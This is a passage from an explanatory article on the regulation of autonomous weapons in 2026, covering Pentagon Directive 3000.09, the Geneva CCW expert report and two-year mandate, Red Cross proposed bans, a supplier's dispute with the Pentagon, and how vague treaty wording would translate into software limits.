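| The commander who activates it | The place, the hours and the kind of target | Two kilometres of road, from ten until four, armoured cars only |
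| The contractor | What the software counts as a match | A score above 0.9 from a classifier trained on the contractor's pictures |

Each level may tighten the rules set by the level above but not loosen them. A commander can shorten the permitted hours, for example, but can't permit attacks on ambulances. The contractor's choices can defeat these limits without anyone breaking an order. If the classifier mistakes a bread van for an armoured car, with a score of 0.93, the robot attacks a vehicle that the rules at every other level were meant to protect.

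The people with the most authority write the vaguest rules, which engineers then have to turn into exact values. Much of this translation happens when an army buys the weapon. A briefing by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, listed by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), describes procurement as the phase when officials carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. A purchase contract might therefore specify human control in more detail than a treaty does, for example by requiring that an operator always have ten seconds to cancel a shot.

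### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that the appropriate level can differ between weapons and situations, and that judgment doesn't require manual control. An officer can exercise it by deciding where, when and why to activate the weapon. A robot can therefore satisfy the directive even if nobody approves its individual shots.

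The directive does not ban autonomous weapon systems. It determines which ones need approval from senior officials. Under the 2023 edition, three of them must approve a new system before formal development, and three must do so again before the military fields it. Some kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected;
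- weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against objects such as incoming missiles while an operator supervises;
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way;
- weapons that use non-lethal and non-physical means, such as jamming, against objects.

So a ground robot that shoots down attacking drones while an operator watches would not need the senior review. A robot that fires at infantry without an operator's approval would need it, unless the deputy defense secretary waived it because of an urgent military need.

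One of the directive's design requirements is almost specific enough to program. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or request operator input. The 2012 edition also required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle be designed so that, if it lost contact, it would not choose targets that no operator had selected. Under that rule, a jammed robot could not pick new targets, but it could still continue towards a bunker that an operator had approved ten minutes earlier.

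In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update this policy, according to NDTV. The deadline fell in September, so the 2023 rules may have changed since. An updated directive would be an obvious place for the ethical guidelines that the April targeting doctrine called for.

Definitions may matter as much as the approval procedure. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the definitions need an update because "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning. If officials widened the semi-autonomous category to include weapons that choose among targets of an approved type, many more systems would skip the senior review, although the review would look as strict as before.

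### A supplier that tried to set a limit

Companies can try to add their own limits. In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over fully autonomous weapons, Anthropic argued for a limit on the grounds that the technology is unreliable and that a human should make the final decision. NDTV reports that the Pentagon has used Anthropic's AI tools in Iran operations, so the company was not refusing all military work. The Pentagon says it keeps humans in the loop, so the two may not differ much about present practice. They seem to differ more about whether a supplier may set the limit for future use.

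Anthropic's point about reliability is easier to defend than its position on whether a human should make the final decision. A manufacturer usually knows more than its customers about how its product fails, and a builder who posts a 5-ton limit on a bridge is not taking over transport policy. The Pentagon could also answer the reliability claim with test results. Whether a human should make the final decision is a policy question, and an AI company has no special authority on it. Voters can't remove the company's directors, and an army can't easily plan around a supplier that may withdraw its consent during a war.

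The limit also covers only one company's product, and the Pentagon can turn to a competitor or to a model that anyone can download. A supplier may know little about what happens on a classified network. Small image classifiers, which are enough to trigger a gun, don't come from companies like Anthropic. An objection that the technology is not *yet* reliable enough will no longer apply once the technology improves enough. A supplier's refusal can delay a particular weapon, especially where replacing the software is slow, but it can't replace a law.

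### What other governments want

Governments discuss common rules in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It expected such weapons to reduce harm. It also called human control important, but wanted each state to choose the form that control takes. That condition leaves little of the commitment, because other states can hardly accuse a state of lacking control if it defines control for itself. Russia offered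 the meeting no evidence that these weapons reduce harm. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July is evidence against that claim, though it is only one case.

China said at the same meeting that it supports developing rules within the convention and wants a next step that everyone can accept. A Chinese paper from 2022 proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five features of them: they are lethal, work without human control for the whole task, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, one with a stop button would be allowed, and China can support the ban without giving up any weapon that an army is likely to want.

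Britain welcomed the experts' report and asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support", but its statement did not ask for a binding treaty. Its 2022 defence policy opposes weapons that operate without "context-appropriate" human involvement, a term about as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate". Israel joined the United States and Russia in November in opposing a quick move to binding rules, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Ukraine, like Russia, had earlier insisted that the definition cover only "lethal" systems.

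The opponents mainly argue that existing law is enough, a view ThePrint attributes to the United States and Russia, among others. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the experts on 4 September that their work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, and that nothing in it should restrict research and industry or require states to share source code or training data.

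Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law addresses states and people, not machines, and may leave nobody accountable. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation wanted to keep the words "human control" because somebody has to be legally responsible if an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. Austria argued that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way.

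Opponents of a new treaty are right that attacking civilians with a robot is illegal with or without one. They are less convincing about supervision, because the laws of war don't specify how long a commander may leave a weapon active or how wide an area it may search, and two competent lawyers could give very different answers. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, notes that most states favour a binding agreement but those with the technology are reluctant. This division is unsurprising because states without such weapons give up little by agreeing to limit them.

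### What the experts agreed in September 2026

From 2024, the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the CCW GGE on LAWS) worked on "elements of an instrument", a phrase that let delegations draft rules without deciding whether the result would be a treaty. They had 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gave them a draft to amend, and they adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

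The report defines the weapons, affirms that the laws of war apply to them and sets out related prohibitions. It requires human judgment and control, lists measures to reduce risk during development and use, and covers responsibility and accountability. It recommends that the November conference endorse these elements and decide by consensus how to continue.

The draft of December 2025 contained a paragraph under which states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. In den Bosch removed a later version of it on 3 September to reach consensus. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that he feared "should" would weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but still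 supported the text.

Another change could matter to the people using the weapon. The December draft asked states to ensure that commanders and operators understood a weapon's capabilities and limits. In den Bosch reasoned that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised text asked only that it be possible to understand them. A manufacturer can meet that standard by supplying a good manual, even if nobody reads it. The earlier version would have required the army to check whether the officer who activates the weapon knows, for example, that it often fails to recognise wounded soldiers.

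Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that "must" in the text only describes obligations a state already has, and that references to human judgment and control create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. Articles of War, a law blog at the US military academy at West Point, similarly concludes that the report does little more than repeat existing law. That seems a fair judgement of its legal content. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but it too called the result a solid basis for negotiations. After a decade of talks, governments at least had a common description of the weapons under discussion.

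### The Red Cross's bans

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon, those whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people. The July 2026 draft already contained much of the first ban, prohibiting the use of an autonomous weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. In a paper written before the final session, the ICRC urged governments to keep this prohibition and a requirement that the weapon's operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

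The second ban was missing, so the ICRC proposed a sentence that would forbid developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording resembles the 1997 mine ban treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban would apply in all circumstances, even against a remote trench full of enemy soldiers.

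The ICRC gives three reasons. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. Police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify them.

Better recognition software would weaken the first reason but not the other two, and accurate weapons may even appeal more to criminals. The strongest objection comes from armies short of infantry, because the ban would rule out a robot that holds a trench on its own. Someone on foot could also easily capture a robot that can fire only at vehicles. A remote operator could still fire the gun, but not if the link were jammed, so the ban would make fixed positions harder to defend. It also wouldn't stop autonomous weapons from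 killing people, since they could still fire at tanks, which normally have crews.

The ICRC also proposed that armies use autonomous weapons only against "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The December draft had restricted the weapons to "military objects", but the July draft dropped the restriction. Most autonomous weapons already in service are aimed at such objects, so the ICRC's rule would mainly prevent armies from extending their use to houses, lorries and bridges, which are lawful targets only at certain times.

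### A two-year mandate in November

The Seventh Review Conference met from 16 to 21 November 2026 and could have opened treaty negotiations. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument, according to Khaama Press.

Supporters could point to large numbers of states, though the counts measure different things. In August the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the experts' text, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties, just over half. Reuters reported that by November around 100 countries backed binding rules within a short time. The highest count was in October, when 163 states used a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, to call for negotiations on an instrument.

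The vote of 163 shows very wide support for the subject, but it is weaker evidence of support for a treaty. "An instrument" need not be binding, and a UN General Assembly resolution can't order the convention's parties to do anything. The convention has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 are outside it and have no say in its decisions. A year earlier, in resolution 80/57, the General Assembly had asked the parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiation". The experts completed them, but negotiation still depended on governments that didn't want it.

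The conference ended after four o'clock on Saturday morning. Some formal meetings had been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and negotiators spent hours of the last night on a few words. Some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

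The expert group now has two years to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. The Secretary-General had wanted such an instrument finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse.

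That diplomat's assessment is probably the most accurate. Russia had said in September that the group should remain a forum for discussion, and a mandate to develop an instrument goes further than that. But developing a text doesn't commit any government to signing it. Negotiating a treaty doesn't either, although a government that has agreed to negotiate one finds it harder to argue afterwards that no treaty is needed. In 2028 the same governments can still refuse, and the consensus rule will still prevent the others from overruling them.

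Some observers and former military officials therefore say that states should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, as they did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia, China and Israel joined neither. Such a treaty on autonomous weapons could be much stricter, but the countries most likely to build the weapons would probably stay out. Its supporters would have to hope that it influenced those countries anyway, as the mine ban has influenced some armies that never accepted it. Whether this is better than a weak agreement that includes Russia and the United States depends on how weak that agreement turns out to be, so waiting until 2028 has some value. But waiting also gives armies two more years to buy weapons that they would be asked to give up under a later treaty.

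### What would a programmer write?

Suppose a programmer receives the Geneva text and has to turn it into software for a ground robot. The December 2025 draft shows how specific such wording gets, although delegations changed parts of it before September:

| What the draft asks for | What the programmer can write | What somebody else must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks | Four checks before every shot | The four values |
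| No significant change to mission parameters by the system itself | A lock on the settings, and no learning during the mission | What counts as significant |
| Timely deactivation, self-destruction or something similar | A stop command and a timer | How many seconds are "timely" |
| Effects that people can anticipate and limit | Nothing directly, though testers can measure errors | An acceptable error rate, and the places where it holds |
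| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | A screen and a veto button, perhaps | How much control suits this context |
| Compliance with proportionality | Nothing, unless someone has already made the judgment | The judgment |

She can learn from the first three rows which controls to build, but not where to set them. A robot without a timer or a boundary would plainly fall short. But one army might allow a robot one square kilometre, one hour and one shot, while another might allow a hundred square kilometres, a week and 500 shots. Both could claim to comply, because both have limited the area, the time and the number of attacks.

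The draft joins the mechanisms with "and/or", so it doesn't require both, and a robot with a self-destruct timer but no stop command might pass. A careful programmer would still build both, because the timer works even if the enemy jams the link, but only the stop command helps if the link is working and a family walks into view.

Diplomats have reasons to avoid numerical limits. One hour may be far too long for a gun in a town but too short to be useful for a torpedo waiting in deep water. An enemy could also use any fixed limit to work out how long to hide. Vague wording let 128 governments agree, and it can cover weapons not yet designed. But it leaves national officials and contractors to set the limits without other governments seeing what they choose.

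Worked examples might clarify the rules better than extra adjectives would. The UN's disarmament research institute has compiled realistic scenarios with legal questions attached and, according to UNODA's programme, ran workshops on them for delegates on four mornings of the last expert session. Programmers would also need the answers. If governments published theirs, programmers could test their software against them, and everyone could see where the governments disagreed. Most governments would refuse to answer in detail, because their answers would reveal when their robots hold fire, but they could still publish answers for the clear cases.

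Compliance would be hard to check even if the rules were precisely worded. Inspectors can count missiles in a silo, but they can't tell from the outside whether a robot needs its operator's approval to fire, and a software update could change that overnight. Türkiye insists on keeping source code and training data private, which makes sense for any army that fears espionage, but other states would then have to rely on each army's own reviews or on what investigators find after something has gone wrong.

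The Red Cross's proposals come closest to something a programmer could use. To follow the ban on targeting people, she would leave every human category out of the robot's target list and test that a person alone never triggers a shot. A soldier on a motorcycle would still be a hard case, because his body makes up much of what the camera sees. The second proposal would rule out that target, because it allows attacks only on objects that are military by nature, and a motorcycle is not. Her list would then contain things like tanks, radars and missiles, and the commander would still have to check who was standing next to them.
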